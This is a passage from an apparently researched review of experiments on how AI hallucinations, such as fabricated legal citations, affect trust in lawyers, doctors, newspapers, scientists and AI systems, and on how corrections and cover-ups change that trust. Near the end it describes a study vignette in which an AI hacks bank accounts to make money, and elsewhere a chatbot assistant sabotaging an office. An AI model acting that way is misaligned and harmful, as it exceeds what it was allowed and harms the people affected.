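The researchers also asked 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in malpractice cases. The German public rated a doctor who gave the unusual dose almost the same whether the AI had recommended it (4.80) or not (4.73), but physicians rated that doctor about 0.8 points higher if the AI had recommended it. Professionals may therefore be more willing than the public to accept reliance on AI as an excuse, at least in medicine, though judges in the fabricated-citation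 cases have shown no such tendency.

Neither experiment gives lawyers much reason for comfort. Participants in both were told that the hospital routinely used the cancer system, and those in the 2020 experiment were also told that it had all the necessary regulatory approvals. Schwartz, by contrast, used a general chatbot that he had never tried before. The doctor also had no simple way to discover that the advice was wrong for this patient. A fabricated citation is much easier to catch, so under attribution theory the AI's advice should be a much weaker excuse for a lawyer.

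The experiments show that people judge a doctor more favorably for following AI advice than for rejecting it. Neither included a doctor who had no AI, so the results don't show whether people judge a doctor who follows bad AI advice more or less favorably than one who makes the same mistake without AI.

### Why the results differ

These findings seem to conflict, largely because the researchers asked different questions. AI involvement counted against hospitals in Choi and colleagues' research, but AI advice protected doctors in the American cancer experiments. AI made no significant difference to trust in an academic adviser, yet it raised the perceived expertise of an ultrasound technician.

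| Experiment | What went wrong | Whom people judged, and on what | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues, as reported by Open Minds | Nothing | The doctor: competence, trustworthiness, empathy | Lower ratings for doctors who used AI |
| Kim and colleagues, advising | The adviser erred and the AI was right | The adviser, the AI and the team: trust | The adviser lost trust and the AI gained none |
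| Kim and colleagues, ultrasound | The technician erred and the AI was right | The technician, the AI and the team: trust | Same pattern in the combined data; automatic AI raised perceived expertise |
| Choi and colleagues, as reported by Cambridge Judge Business School | Medical care involving AI, a doctor or both harmed a patient | The hospital: responsibility, complaints, legal action | More responsibility with AI, less if the doctor was closely involved |
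| Bernstein and colleagues, as reported by Brown University | The radiologist missed something that the AI found or also missed | The radiologist: legal liability | Worse for the radiologist if the AI had found it |
| Tobia and colleagues; Tacconelli and colleagues | The doctor followed wrong AI advice or rejected correct advice | The doctor: reasonableness of the decision | Following the AI generally looked better than rejecting it |

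How much people blame a professional for a mistake depends heavily on whether the AI was also wrong. If the AI was right, its output is evidence against the professional, as it was for the radiologist who missed a bleed that the software had found. If both were wrong, the AI's mistake can suggest that the task was difficult, which helps the professional. A fabricated citation is closer to this second case, but only if people accept that the mistake was hard to avoid.

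How much work the professional did before approving the result also matters. Choi and colleagues found a milder reaction when the doctor had made an independent assessment. The doctor in the cancer experiments had reviewed the patient's file before deciding on a dose. None of these experiments tested a professional who approved a result without doing the work behind it, as lawyers do when they sign filings without checking the citations.

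Finally, the researchers asked about different targets, and people can blame one more without blaming another less. Someone can think that a doctor acted reasonably in following the AI and also that the hospital should pay for the harm, so a finding that AI protects the doctor from blame does not contradict a finding that it exposes the hospital to it. The comparisons also differed. Choi and colleagues compared harm with AI to harm without it, whereas every version of the cancer experiments included AI advice. A doctor could therefore be better off following an AI system than defying it, but better off still if the hospital did not have one.

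None of these experiments asked participants about the profession as a whole. Participants in the advising experiment who marked their adviser down by 20 points may have thought no less of academic advisers in general, or may have decided that none of them can be relied on. We can't tell which from their answers, so separate experiments are needed to test whether one failure changes how people judge other professionals or other AI systems.

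## Experiments on whether a failure spreads to others

To measure spillover, researchers tell people about one failure and then ask them about someone or something that had no part in it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 such experiments with 3,724 participants, mostly using stories about government benefits. Participants held an algorithm's failure against other algorithms more than they held a person's failure against other people.

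In Study 1b, a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans read a news article about errors in British welfare payments that had pushed people into hunger and debt. Half read that an algorithm had made the calculations, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm (or person) would be to get Social Security payments wrong for the state of Arkansas. The average rating was 4.81 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the person (d = 0.35).

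Study 1a used the story of Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care fell from 56 hours to 32, and participants answered questions about errors in Kentucky. The effect was almost the same size (d = 0.36). It was also similar among 202 people who worked or had trained in computing and technology (d = 0.34), so knowing about technology doesn't seem to stop people from generalizing this way.

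All of these participants read about a failure before making any ratings, so the experiments can compare the two kinds of failure but can't show how much either one changed participants' opinions. The 4.30 for the second person might be higher than it would have been without the story, or it might be what Americans think of benefits officials anyway.

### Whether people simply distrust algorithms

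The gap might exist without any spillover if people already expected algorithms to do worse. Many people show algorithm aversion, which *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) defines as preferring human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally outperform them. In the best-known experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict things like the success of business students. People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became much less likely to rely on it, even when it had done better than the human forecaster. They lost trust in the algorithm that made the mistakes, whereas Longoni and colleagues asked about a different algorithm.

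In Study 2, Longoni and colleagues tried to give all 502 participants the same expectations by telling them that 35 to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are wrong. The gap remained (5.44 for a second algorithm against 4.77 for a second person, d = 0.55). Participants also rated how alike the algorithms, or the people, doing such work around the country were, and the ratings were much higher for algorithms (5.60 against 4.46, d = 0.96). In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap. The result did not depend on participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI or on whether they thought the failure had an internal or an external cause.

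Participants rated the similarity after judging the second algorithm, so some may have chosen a rating that justified their judgment. Study 3 avoids this by changing the perceived similarity directly. Half of its 403 participants read that different states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. Without this information, the averages were 5.28 for the algorithm and 4.39 for the person. With it, they were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that was not statistically significant.

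A general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite that note, so Study 3 is good evidence for perceived homogeneity. But participants read in the note that these algorithms would be hard to put in one group, and some may have taken this as a hint about how to answer.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found in four experiments (*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*) that people generalize more from AI errors than from comparable human ones. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people generalize because they see AI systems as alike, a company whose rival's chatbot has failed should explain how its own product differs. If they generalize because they think AI can't learn, the company would do better to show that its product improves after errors.

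How much more harshly people judge algorithms may also depend on what they are used to. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) told 594 people that a college's admissions officer or algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 applicants who would later drop out. Participants rated how serious and worrying this was from 1 to 6. When they had read that colleges normally use human officers, the average ratings were 5.01 for the algorithm's mistakes and 4.23 for the officer's. When they had read that colleges normally use algorithms, the averages were 4.91 and 4.60.

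The gap shrank mainly because people became harsher towards the human. If the same happens in law as AI becomes common, clients may become less forgiving of lawyers who make mistakes without it.

Trust in an AI can fall more steeply than trust in a human without ending up lower, if it starts higher. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated the reliability of an AI adviser at 5.4 when it was helpful and 4.0 when its help was mixed. The ratings for a human adviser were 4.3 and 3.8, so the two were roughly level when their help was mixed.

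### When a person supervises the algorithm

Professionals usually promise to check what an AI tool produces, and Study 5 by Longoni and colleagues tested a similar arrangement. Its 304 participants read about wrong disability benefit calculations in Michigan and then rated how likely errors were in Ohio. The average rating was 5.39 among those who read about a failed algorithm and then judged another algorithm working alone, compared with 4.60 among those who read about a failed person and then judged another person. A third group read about the failed algorithm and then judged one that would make only a first calculation, with a person making the final decision. Their average was 4.30, not significantly different from the rating for a person.

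Human oversight therefore removed the extra spillover from the algorithm's failure. This looks encouraging for a lawyer who uses AI for a first draft, but the algorithm that failed in Michigan had been working alone, and no participant read about a failure that a human supervisor had missed. A promise that a lawyer checks everything may be much less reassuring after a story like *Mata*, in which the human check failed.

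### Trust in another institution

Of the studies by Longoni and colleagues, Study 8 comes closest to measuring institutional trust. Its 200 participants read about the failure of an algorithm (or a person) that police in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, employed to monitor and prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust a different police department, in Rhode Island, if it employed an algorithm (or a person). Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the department with the algorithm and 4.02 for the one with the person. The effect size was 1.13, about three times as large as in Study 1b.

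This result is weaker evidence than it appears that one institution's AI failure destroys trust in another. The question about Rhode Island mentioned the algorithm, and many people might object to police using an algorithm to monitor families even if no such algorithm had ever failed. Longoni and colleagues report no group that rated the department without first reading about a failure.

The published averages fit two possibilities equally well. If people who hadn't read about a failure would have rated the department 2.7 with an algorithm and 4.2 with a person, then each failure lowered trust by only about 0.2 points, and the algorithm's failure did no extra damage. If they would have rated it 4.2 in both cases, then the algorithm's failure lowered trust by almost 1.7 points and the person's by about 0.2.

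The researchers' analysis somewhat supports the first explanation. Participants' belief that the second algorithm would fail accounted for only 0.36 of the 1.5-point gap in trust. Most of the gap must have come from something else, and a dislike of police algorithms is an obvious candidate.

Study 8 also included no questions about police departments that use no algorithm, or about the police as a whole. For professions, it suggests at most that a law firm known for using AI might suffer from another firm's AI error. It doesn't show whether a firm that avoids AI would suffer too.

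Other experiments in the series tested whether people would still use a public service. After reading about a failure in Michigan, people rated how likely they would be to apply for disability benefits in their own state if they needed them, on a scale from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). The averages were 3.15 if the state used an algorithm and 2.63 if it used a person (d = 0.27). People were warier of the algorithm, but both averages are on the "likely" side of the scale. On average, they would still have applied for the benefits, which they couldn't get from another government.

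Study 7 is more relevant to employers. Its 299 participants read about a scandal over wrong benefit calculations that involved an algorithm, a person or a brand. They rated the chance of the same failure elsewhere at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. The last two ratings did not differ significantly. Participants mostly assumed that people had made the brand's decisions. When a firm like Deloitte publishes invented references, the damage to others may thus depend on how headlines describe the failure. Readers who see it as an AI failure may become warier of other AI tools, while those who see it as Deloitte's failure may generalize less.

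### Mistakes that no person would make

The kind of mistake matters as well as who made it. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) centres on "human projection", the assumption that whatever is hard for people is also hard for AI. If a person fails an easy maths problem, we have good reason to doubt their ability at maths. People apply the same reasoning to AI, where it can mislead them.

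The researchers gave 414 school maths problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, a model that is now very old. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but whether ChatGPT solved a problem was unrelated to how many people solved it. Other participants then predicted ChatGPT's performance. They expected it to do better on problems that people find easy, and they lost more confidence in it after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one.

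A field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, produced similar results. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install it, or advice on baby food. Neither answer helps, but the first is a mistake a person could make. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real answers that parents had rated equally useless, though one was more reasonable than the other. They showed each of about 900 parents and expectant parents either the more reasonable kind of answer or the less reasonable kind.

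Trust in Dewey fell 75% further among people who saw the unreasonable answers than among those who saw the reasonable mistakes. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some parenting articles, 39% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the second. Only 1.3% went on to use it, compared with 3.3%. Yet parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful.

A fabricated citation is much like the baby food answer. A tired junior lawyer might cite a weak case or misread one, but would hardly ever make up a case with named judges and a docket number. A model that can't recall an obscure case may still summarise a document accurately when given the text, so a fabricated citation doesn't show that a chatbot is useless for any legal work, though readers who see one may decide that it is.

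The same reasoning is much more justified when applied to the lawyer. Any lawyer can easily look up a case, so failing to do so is informative about how that lawyer works. One story can therefore lead people to distrust the tool too much and the lawyer about the right amount.

Other evidence casts some doubt on how general human projection is. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* describes a 2026 experiment in which 577 people used AI to generate diagrams and saw it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on easier or harder tasks. People used it less when it made more errors, but errors on easy tasks didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Perhaps people who can see a tool's whole record pay less attention to how silly each mistake looks. But in another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, even after 60 rounds of feedback, many participants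 still misjudged where ChatGPT was better than people. Participants judged this better when the researchers described ChatGPT as a "black box" instead of giving it a name and a human manner.

### From one assistant to all assistants

Most of these experiments are about trust in AI. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, also asked whether one worker's bad behaviour changes how people see an occupation. In their first study, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, disrupting the whole department. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to act immorally in various ways, and did the same for human or chatbot assistants in general.

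In the second study, 684 people got nearly the same story about an assistant called Ezal, but were asked about "humans, in general" and "AIs, in general". The table gives their average ratings of immorality after the harmless and harmful versions.

| Who misbehaved | Rating of that assistant | Group judged | Rating of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, first study | 2.63 to 4.53 | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 to 3.93 |
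| Human, first study | 2.67 to 5.30 | Human assistants | 2.67 to 3.49 |
| AI called Ezal, second study | 2.38 to 5.17 | AIs in general | 2.51 to 3.61 |
| Human called Ezal, second study | 2.70 to 5.58 | Humans in general | 4.05 to 4.15 |

The paper's title comes from the second study, in which sabotage by one AI lowered people's opinion of all AIs, while sabotage by one human had almost no effect on their opinion of humanity. But humanity is an odd group to compare with a profession. Participants know thousands of people, belong to the group themselves and already had a fairly low opinion of it, so one saboteur in an office was unlikely to change their minds.

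Human assistants are a much better comparison because they share an occupation. One person's bad act did spread to the rating of human assistants, which rose by 0.82 points, nearly a third of the 2.63-point rise for the individual. The standard errors imply an effect size of about 0.7. The rating of chatbot assistants rose by 1.19 points, but the difference between this increase and the one for human assistants was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

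Longoni and colleagues argue that people see AI systems as alike because AI is an out-group, a group they don't belong to. They compared AI systems with "people", but lawyers are also an out-group for most of the public, who may think lawyers are more alike than people in general are. If so, one lawyer's failure would spread to other lawyers more than the results for "a person employed by the state" suggest.

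There are good reasons not to apply the figure of nearly a third to lawyers. The assistant committed sabotage, which is far worse than forgetting to check a citation. The ratings measured expected immorality, and someone could think lawyers are honest but still doubt their competence with AI. Participants had no other information about these assistants, whereas most people already have opinions about lawyers, doctors and journalists. They also judged the group minutes after reading the story.

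In their second study, Manoli and colleagues also gave the assistant a name, widened the group, and had everyone rate both humans and AIs. Any of these changes could have stopped the spillover among humans. Knowing whether the name made a difference would be useful because news reports nearly always name the lawyer.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have measured trust in lawyers, scientists or journalists as a group after one member's AI error. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, says that the pressure from generative AI on trust in science is "only beginning to be charted". *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople preferred legal advice from a language model to advice from lawyers, but it did not test how they react to a lawyer's error.

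The nearest equivalent in journalism is *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, a field experiment by Campante, Durante and colleagues with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. The researchers showed some readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. These readers' trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. But their daily visits to its website and app rose by 2.5% immediately afterward, and five months later the newspaper had kept 1.1% more of its subscribers.

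The readers apparently trusted all news a little less and valued a fairly reliable source more. But no journalist had made an error. If Süddeutsche Zeitung had itself published a fake image, its readers would have had less reason to turn to it for reliable news.

The existing experiments support a fairly confident prediction that, after a well-publicised hallucination, people will trust other AI systems less, even ones that have little in common with the system that failed. The evidence for professions is thin. Manoli and colleagues' first study makes some spillover to an occupation plausible, at least for a few minutes, but gives no good estimate of its size.

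The damage might also fall mainly on professionals who are known to use AI, though nobody has tested this. Readers may start to think of "lawyers who use ChatGPT" as a separate group whose members are fairly alike because they rely on the same tool. That would fit Study 8, where participants gave low ratings to a second police department that used an algorithm. It would also protect lawyers who say they don't use AI.

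In a direct test, researchers would give each person one of four stories about a lawyer, who either uses AI or doesn't and either makes an error or doesn't. They would then ask people how much they trust that lawyer, the law firm, the AI tool, another lawyer who uses AI, another who doesn't, and lawyers in general. The researchers would have to vary the order of the questions, because Bless and Schwarz found that the order could reverse the effect of a scandal. They should also repeat the questions some weeks later.

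Such a test would need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each. For an effect the size of the one in Study 1b (d = 0.35), that is about 130 per group. For a fall of 0.1 standard deviations, like the one among the German readers, it is 1,600. Testing whether an AI error lowers trust by 0.1 standard deviations more than an ordinary error means comparing two differences, which takes about 3,200 people for each of the four stories, or 12,800 altogether. A study with a few hundred participants could easily miss a real loss of trust in lawyers.

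## Experiments on admitting error

Sullivan & Cromwell admitted its fake citations nine days after filing them, while the lawyers in *Mata* defended theirs for weeks. Researchers have tested how admitting an error, denying it or saying nothing affects trust, but almost always with news outlets and scientists whose mistakes had nothing to do with AI. These experiments probably indicate whether admitting an AI error raises or lowers trust, but they are a poor guide to how much, since people may judge a mistake more or less harshly when they hear that AI caused it.

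### A broadcaster that retracts a story

Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, showed 2,862 people in the United States a simulated Twitter feed containing a false report from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) that a Toronto man had become an executioner for ISIS. Each person then saw a second feed that contained, at random, a CBC tweet retracting the story, an outsider's tweet questioning it, both, or neither.

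Among people who saw neither tweet, 63.3% thought the claim that a Canadian had become an ISIS executioner was at least somewhat accurate. The share was 53.2% after the outsider's tweet and 19.0% after the retraction. The table compares the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 4, with those of people who saw neither tweet.

| Tweets about the error | Accuracy of beliefs | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
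| The CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| The outsider's question | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| The retraction, then the question | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| The question, then the retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction had a large effect on beliefs (d = 0.91) and a very small one on trust in the CBC (d = 0.12). It lowered trust by 0.11 points, which is equivalent to 11 people in every 100 moving down one step, say from a "great deal" of trust to a "fair amount", and nobody else changing. The outsider's tweet lowered trust by 0.06 points, and the gap between the two drops could easily be chance, but it corrected far fewer people than the retraction did. When people saw both tweets, the order had no measurable effect on trust.

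The result disappointed Dan Gillmor, one of the researchers. In Nieman Lab's *The corrections dilemma* (2023), he recalls predicting that corrections would make audiences "believe you less but trust you more."

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of admitting an error, however. People who saw neither tweet never found out that the story was false, so the 0.11-point fall combines the effects of learning about the mistake and seeing the CBC admit it. Separating these effects would have required a group that learned the same facts from an outsider. The outsider in the experiment only asked why news organisations had relied on "such an unreliable source", whereas someone who finds a fabricated citation can usually prove it.

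Trust in the CBC fell most among people with the most general trust in the media. Toff and Simon found the same pattern when they labelled news as AI-generated, so a correction that mentions AI might reduce trust most among an outlet's most trusting readers. But many of these Americans were unfamiliar with the CBC, and a newspaper's regular readers may react less to a single retraction.

### A scientist who admits being wrong

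Other experiments compare responses to a failure that readers already know about. In research by the psychologist Adam Fetterman and a colleague, described in the University of Houston's *Common*, participants read about a scientist whose finding another researcher could not reproduce. The scientist admitted being wrong, insisted that the effect was real, or declined to comment. Participants rated the scientist who admitted being wrong higher on expertise, integrity and benevolence.

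The admission helped the individual but did not significantly change trust in science as a whole, or in psychology or medicine. In one of the five experiments, support for funding science was slightly lower after an admission than when nobody had asked the scientist for a response, but there was no such difference for funding psychology. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) surveyed 281 published scientists, who also thought better of a researcher who admitted being wrong than of one who didn't.

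*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) tested a milder kind of admission. In the first study, 337 people read an interview with a fictional psychologist, who said either that an old study of his had weaknesses and was probably not quite right, or that it had no weaknesses. People rated the self-critical psychologist higher for integrity and benevolence. They rated his expertise and the credibility of his future research about the same in both versions.

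This comparison favors self-criticism, because the alternative was a researcher who claimed that his work had no flaws. A second study therefore added a neutral interview in which the researcher expressed no view about his old findings. On a six-point scale, his average rating for integrity and benevolence was 5.00 when he expressed doubts, 4.79 in the neutral interview, and 4.23 when he called his findings definite. The difference between 5.00 and 4.79 was not statistically significant. When he called his findings definite, he was rated significantly lower than in the other two interviews on every measure, including expertise. Claiming certainty therefore lowered trust in him, while expressing doubts raised it little, if at all.

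Both samples came from mailing lists and social networks, and the second consisted mostly of students. A bigger problem with applying the results to AI errors is that doubting an old finding is much less embarrassing than admitting to citing a source that doesn't exist. The psychologist in the first study even said that he now knew more about research methods, which made him sound like a better scientist than before.

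Altenmüller and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment on a science blogger who admitted overgeneralizing in a post. Readers rated that blogger higher for integrity and benevolence but lower for expertise, perhaps because they saw a careless mistake that could happen again. A fabricated citation is much more like the blogger's mistake. A lawyer who promptly admits one might therefore seem more honest but less competent, and a client who needs a competent lawyer may not think the honesty makes up for that.

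### From some scientists to all scientists

Fetterman's research asked about science as a whole, but everyone in it had read about a failure. Ophir and Jamieson (2021), in *The effects of media narratives about failures and discoveries in science*, tested whether reading about failures lowers trust in the first place. In early 2019, they assigned 4,497 American adults to read one of five kinds of story, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center, directed by Jamieson, describes:

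- a discovery, such as a new treatment for leukemia
- a retraction after dishonest conduct, such as one involving research on eating behaviour
- science in crisis, with an "alarming increase in the number of retractions"
- scientists working through a problem, such as psychologists trying to make their studies more reliable
- baseball, as a control

This is the closest existing test of spillover to a profession, because people read about failures by some scientists and then rated scientists in general. The baseball group also allows a fall in trust to be measured, which Longoni and colleagues could not do.

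Stories about problems lowered trust in scientists, but the effects were small, and support for funding science did not change. The crisis story had more effects than the stories about dishonest conduct or about working through a problem. Its effects are also the hardest to interpret as spillover, because it contained a direct claim that science as a whole was in trouble. Readers who trusted scientists less afterwards may just have believed that claim, whereas readers of the story about dishonest conduct had to generalize on their own from the culprit to other scientists.

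If the same is true of AI errors, a news story about one lawyer's fake citations should damage the profession less than one about the rising total in Charlotin's database. That would be unfortunate, because the total is a poor measure of how careful lawyers are. Ophir told the University at Buffalo (2021) that putting a failure in context can reduce the harm. For lawyers, the context could include who made the errors and how many filings contained none.

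Among people with little trust in science, those who thought the problem stories were more typical of science were less likely to believe that science corrects itself, while among people with more trust, they were more likely to believe it. A trusting reader may see frequent retractions as a sign that someone is checking. Roehm and Tybout's idea that typical failures do more harm therefore seems to fit readers who already distrust science, at least for this belief. However, the typicality ratings were the readers' own opinions, so they may reflect the same attitudes as the beliefs they are supposed to explain.

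*No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, a 2025 study from Germany, reports a much larger effect. In a pretest with about 114 people, some read statements scientists had made during the COVID-19 pandemic that turned out to be mostly wrong, while others read statements by the same scientists that turned out to be mostly right. Those who read the wrong statements had less trust in science in general (d = 0.74). Part of this difference may come from the correct statements raising trust, and because the sample was small, plausible values range from 0.36 to 1.12. The pandemic had also affected every participant personally, unlike research on eating behaviour. Ratings of scientists' integrity differed between the groups as much as ratings of their expertise, although a scientist can honestly make a wrong prediction.

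### How people read retractions on social media

A retraction is supposed to show that a journal takes errors seriously, but people may interpret it differently. *Controversial corrections* (Abhari and Horvát, 2024) examined Twitter posts about two withdrawn papers on COVID-19. The first, published in The Lancet in May 2020, concluded that hydroxychloroquine, a drug promoted by President Donald Trump, was ineffective and potentially dangerous. The journal retracted it ten days after publication because the company that supplied the data would not let anyone verify them. The second, published in Current Problems in Cardiology in October 2021, linked COVID-19 vaccines to heart disease. The journal removed it within two weeks and promised to reinstate it or explain the removal, but did neither.

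*How social media twists retracted COVID-19 papers, fueling mistrust in science* (Dolan, 2025) describes how the researchers collected 1,723 tweets that linked to the papers and two people sorted each one by hand. After The Lancet's retraction, hardly anyone defended the study, but many people suggested that the journal had published it to damage Trump. People who had shared the vaccine paper mostly ignored its withdrawal or called it censorship, as one of its authors did. Sceptics thus saw proof of bias or a cover-up in both cases.

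These tweets can't show that the retractions lowered anyone's trust, since many of the people who wrote them probably distrusted scientists already. The two papers were also extreme cases, and most retractions get little public attention. In an analysis of 3,851 retracted papers, online discussion around the time of a retraction was mostly about the incident rather than the research findings. The US National Science Foundation's online repository lists that analysis and Abhari and Horvát's full study, *They Only Silence the Truth*.

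Few people have a political stake in whether a paper on Hong Kong's fertility cites real sources. But when an AI error affects a dispute that already divides people, as the false football match in the West Midlands did, each side can fit the correction into what it already believes. Abhari and Horvát recommend retraction notices that clearly explain the reasons. The cardiology journal's silence offers some support for this, because it let critics supply their own explanation. Explanations have limits, though, since people still saw a conspiracy after The Lancet gave a clearer reason.

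### Naming AI as the cause

No published experiment seems to have compared a correction that blames AI with one that reports the same error without mentioning AI. Existing research gives reasons to expect that blaming AI could either help or hurt trust.

People can put much of the blame on an AI system when it acts in a way its user did not ask for. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They rated the AI's blame at 78.4 on average and the user's at 45. A news outlet that says its AI tool invented a quotation might hope that readers will likewise blame the tool more than the outlet.

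But the user in that story had no professional duty to check what the system did. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) draws on a theory by Malle and colleagues, in which blame for an unintended harm depends on whether someone had the duty and the ability to prevent it. A lawyer who signs a filing has both. By this theory, saying that AI produced a fake citation explains the error but gives people no reason to excuse the lawyer who let it through. Kim and colleagues likewise found that the loss of trust still fell on the human adviser even when an AI assistant was visibly involved.

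*Blaming the Machine* describes an experiment in which mock jurors divide fault among the parties, once with the AI as a possible recipient and once without it. The researchers call fault "blame leakage" when it moves to the remaining people because jurors can no longer assign it to the AI. Readers of a correction face a similar problem, because a chatbot can't apologise, pay damages or lose its job. Even readers who think the software was mostly at fault may direct their anger at the newspaper.

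Naming AI may not make the error look like a one-off either. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* suggests that people generalize from AI errors because they think AI can't learn from them. Readers can believe that a reporter who mixed up two names will be more careful next time, but if they hear that a chatbot made up the names and that the newspaper still uses it, they have reason to expect another mistake. A correction that names AI also reveals that the outlet used it, which can itself reduce trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* reviews an earlier finding that people thought headlines labelled "AI-generated" were less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them.

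So naming AI as the source of a fabricated citation probably looks more like admitting negligence than making an excuse. The error might look more like a one-off if the correction also explains which human check failed and why, as Benj Edwards did after the Ars Technica error. This is a guess, but an experiment could easily test it by giving readers different versions of the same correction.

It is better not to have AI write an apology. *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean article by Jason Lee (2026) on AI-written apologies, describes two experiments in China with mostly student-aged participants. They found apologies and thank-you letters less sincere when there were signs that AI had helped write them, and clearer signs had a larger effect.

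### Whether it pays to keep quiet

Brendan Nyhan, who led the CBC experiment, disagrees that outlets would do better to stay silent about their errors, though its results could tempt them to. He told Nieman Lab that they will "take the hit anyway" when someone else points out the error, and that their audience will be less well informed. A philosopher of science makes a broader argument, in Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less*, that some forms of openness can reduce trust.

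He is clearly right that the audience will be less well informed, but his results give weaker support to the claim about trust. People who saw the outsider's question and then the CBC's retraction trusted the CBC less than people who saw only the question, by a statistically significant 0.08 points, so the CBC would have kept more trust by ignoring that critic.

Admitting an error can preserve more trust than hiding it if people also punish concealment. Suppose that admitting an error always lowers trust in an outlet by 0.11 points, and that hiding it lowers trust only if someone exposes it. If exposure also lowers trust by 0.11 points, the outlet loses less trust on average by hiding the error, unless exposure is certain. If exposure after a cover-up lowers trust by 0.22 points, the outlet loses less on average by admitting the error when the chance of exposure is above 50%. If the drop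 is 0.44 points, that threshold falls to 25%.

Covering up an AI error probably damages trust more than promptly admitting it, though nobody has measured the effect of a cover-up. Jason Lee reports that in 13 experiments from the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants, trust fell most when someone else revealed a person's use of AI. Those experiments tested hidden AI use rather than hidden errors, but a professional who conceals a hallucination usually conceals the AI use too. In Fetterman's research, scientists who refused to admit being wrong were also viewed less favorably than those who admitted it.

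Fabricated citations are also unusually likely to be exposed, because they stay in the public record, where anyone can check them years later. News outlets can't rely on their errors staying hidden either. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers checked 100 newspaper articles that appeared to be AI-generated and 100 that appeared to be human-written. Without any help from the newspapers, they found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second.

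Even when an outlet could keep an error secret, the trust it would preserve does little for its readers. The CBC had relied on an unreliable source, so people who trusted it slightly less after the retraction may have judged it more accurately than before. Nearly two-thirds of participants who saw neither the retraction nor the outsider's tweet believed a false story about a murderer.

Hiding an error can also benefit one member of a profession at the expense of the others. A newspaper that hides a hallucination keeps its readers' trust, but if many newspapers do the same, a clean record stops being evidence of careful work. As in Tirole's model, honest members then suffer along with the others. Lawyers have less freedom to hide errors than newspapers do, because they have a duty to correct false statements to a court.

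## What earlier scandals did to behaviour

After real scandals, people have moved their savings, avoided doctors and dropped lines of research, whereas participants in a vignette experiment can say they trust lawyers less without giving anything up. None of the best-studied scandals involved AI, but they show how far distrust can spread beyond an offender and what helps it spread.

### Using a scandal as an experiment

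Researchers can't randomly choose who is exposed to a scandal, so they use natural experiments. They compare how much behaviour changed among people who happened to be more exposed with how much it changed among people who were less exposed. Suppose the money held by financial advisers grows by 10% in towns where many people lost savings to a fraud, and by 16% in similar towns where few did. A rising stock market would have raised both figures, so the researchers attribute the gap of 6 percentage points to the fraud.

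This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends before the scandal. The method also misses any effect that is the same everywhere. If the fraud had made people in every town equally distrustful, the gap between the two groups' changes would be zero.

### Fraud and honest mistakes

Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, tested whether a retraction harms other people's research on the same topic. They started with 1,104 biomedical papers retracted by 2009. They used subject keywords assigned by professional indexers to find about 60,000 earlier papers on similar topics by different authors. They compared these with about 110,000 papers printed next to them in the same journal issues.

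Relative to the comparison papers, the retracted papers lost 69% of their yearly citations and the related papers lost 5.7%. The loss for related papers grew over time, with no sign of recovery. The average field lost about 75 citations altogether.

The reason for the retraction made a large difference. When a retraction left no usable results, related papers lost 7.8% of their citations if the cause was deliberate deception, but none on average if it was an honest mistake. Retractions that cast no doubt on the results, mostly for plagiarism or duplicate publication, didn't measurably reduce citations to related papers either. Older papers that the retracted one had cited received 6.1% more citations, perhaps because researchers went back to work they could still rely on.

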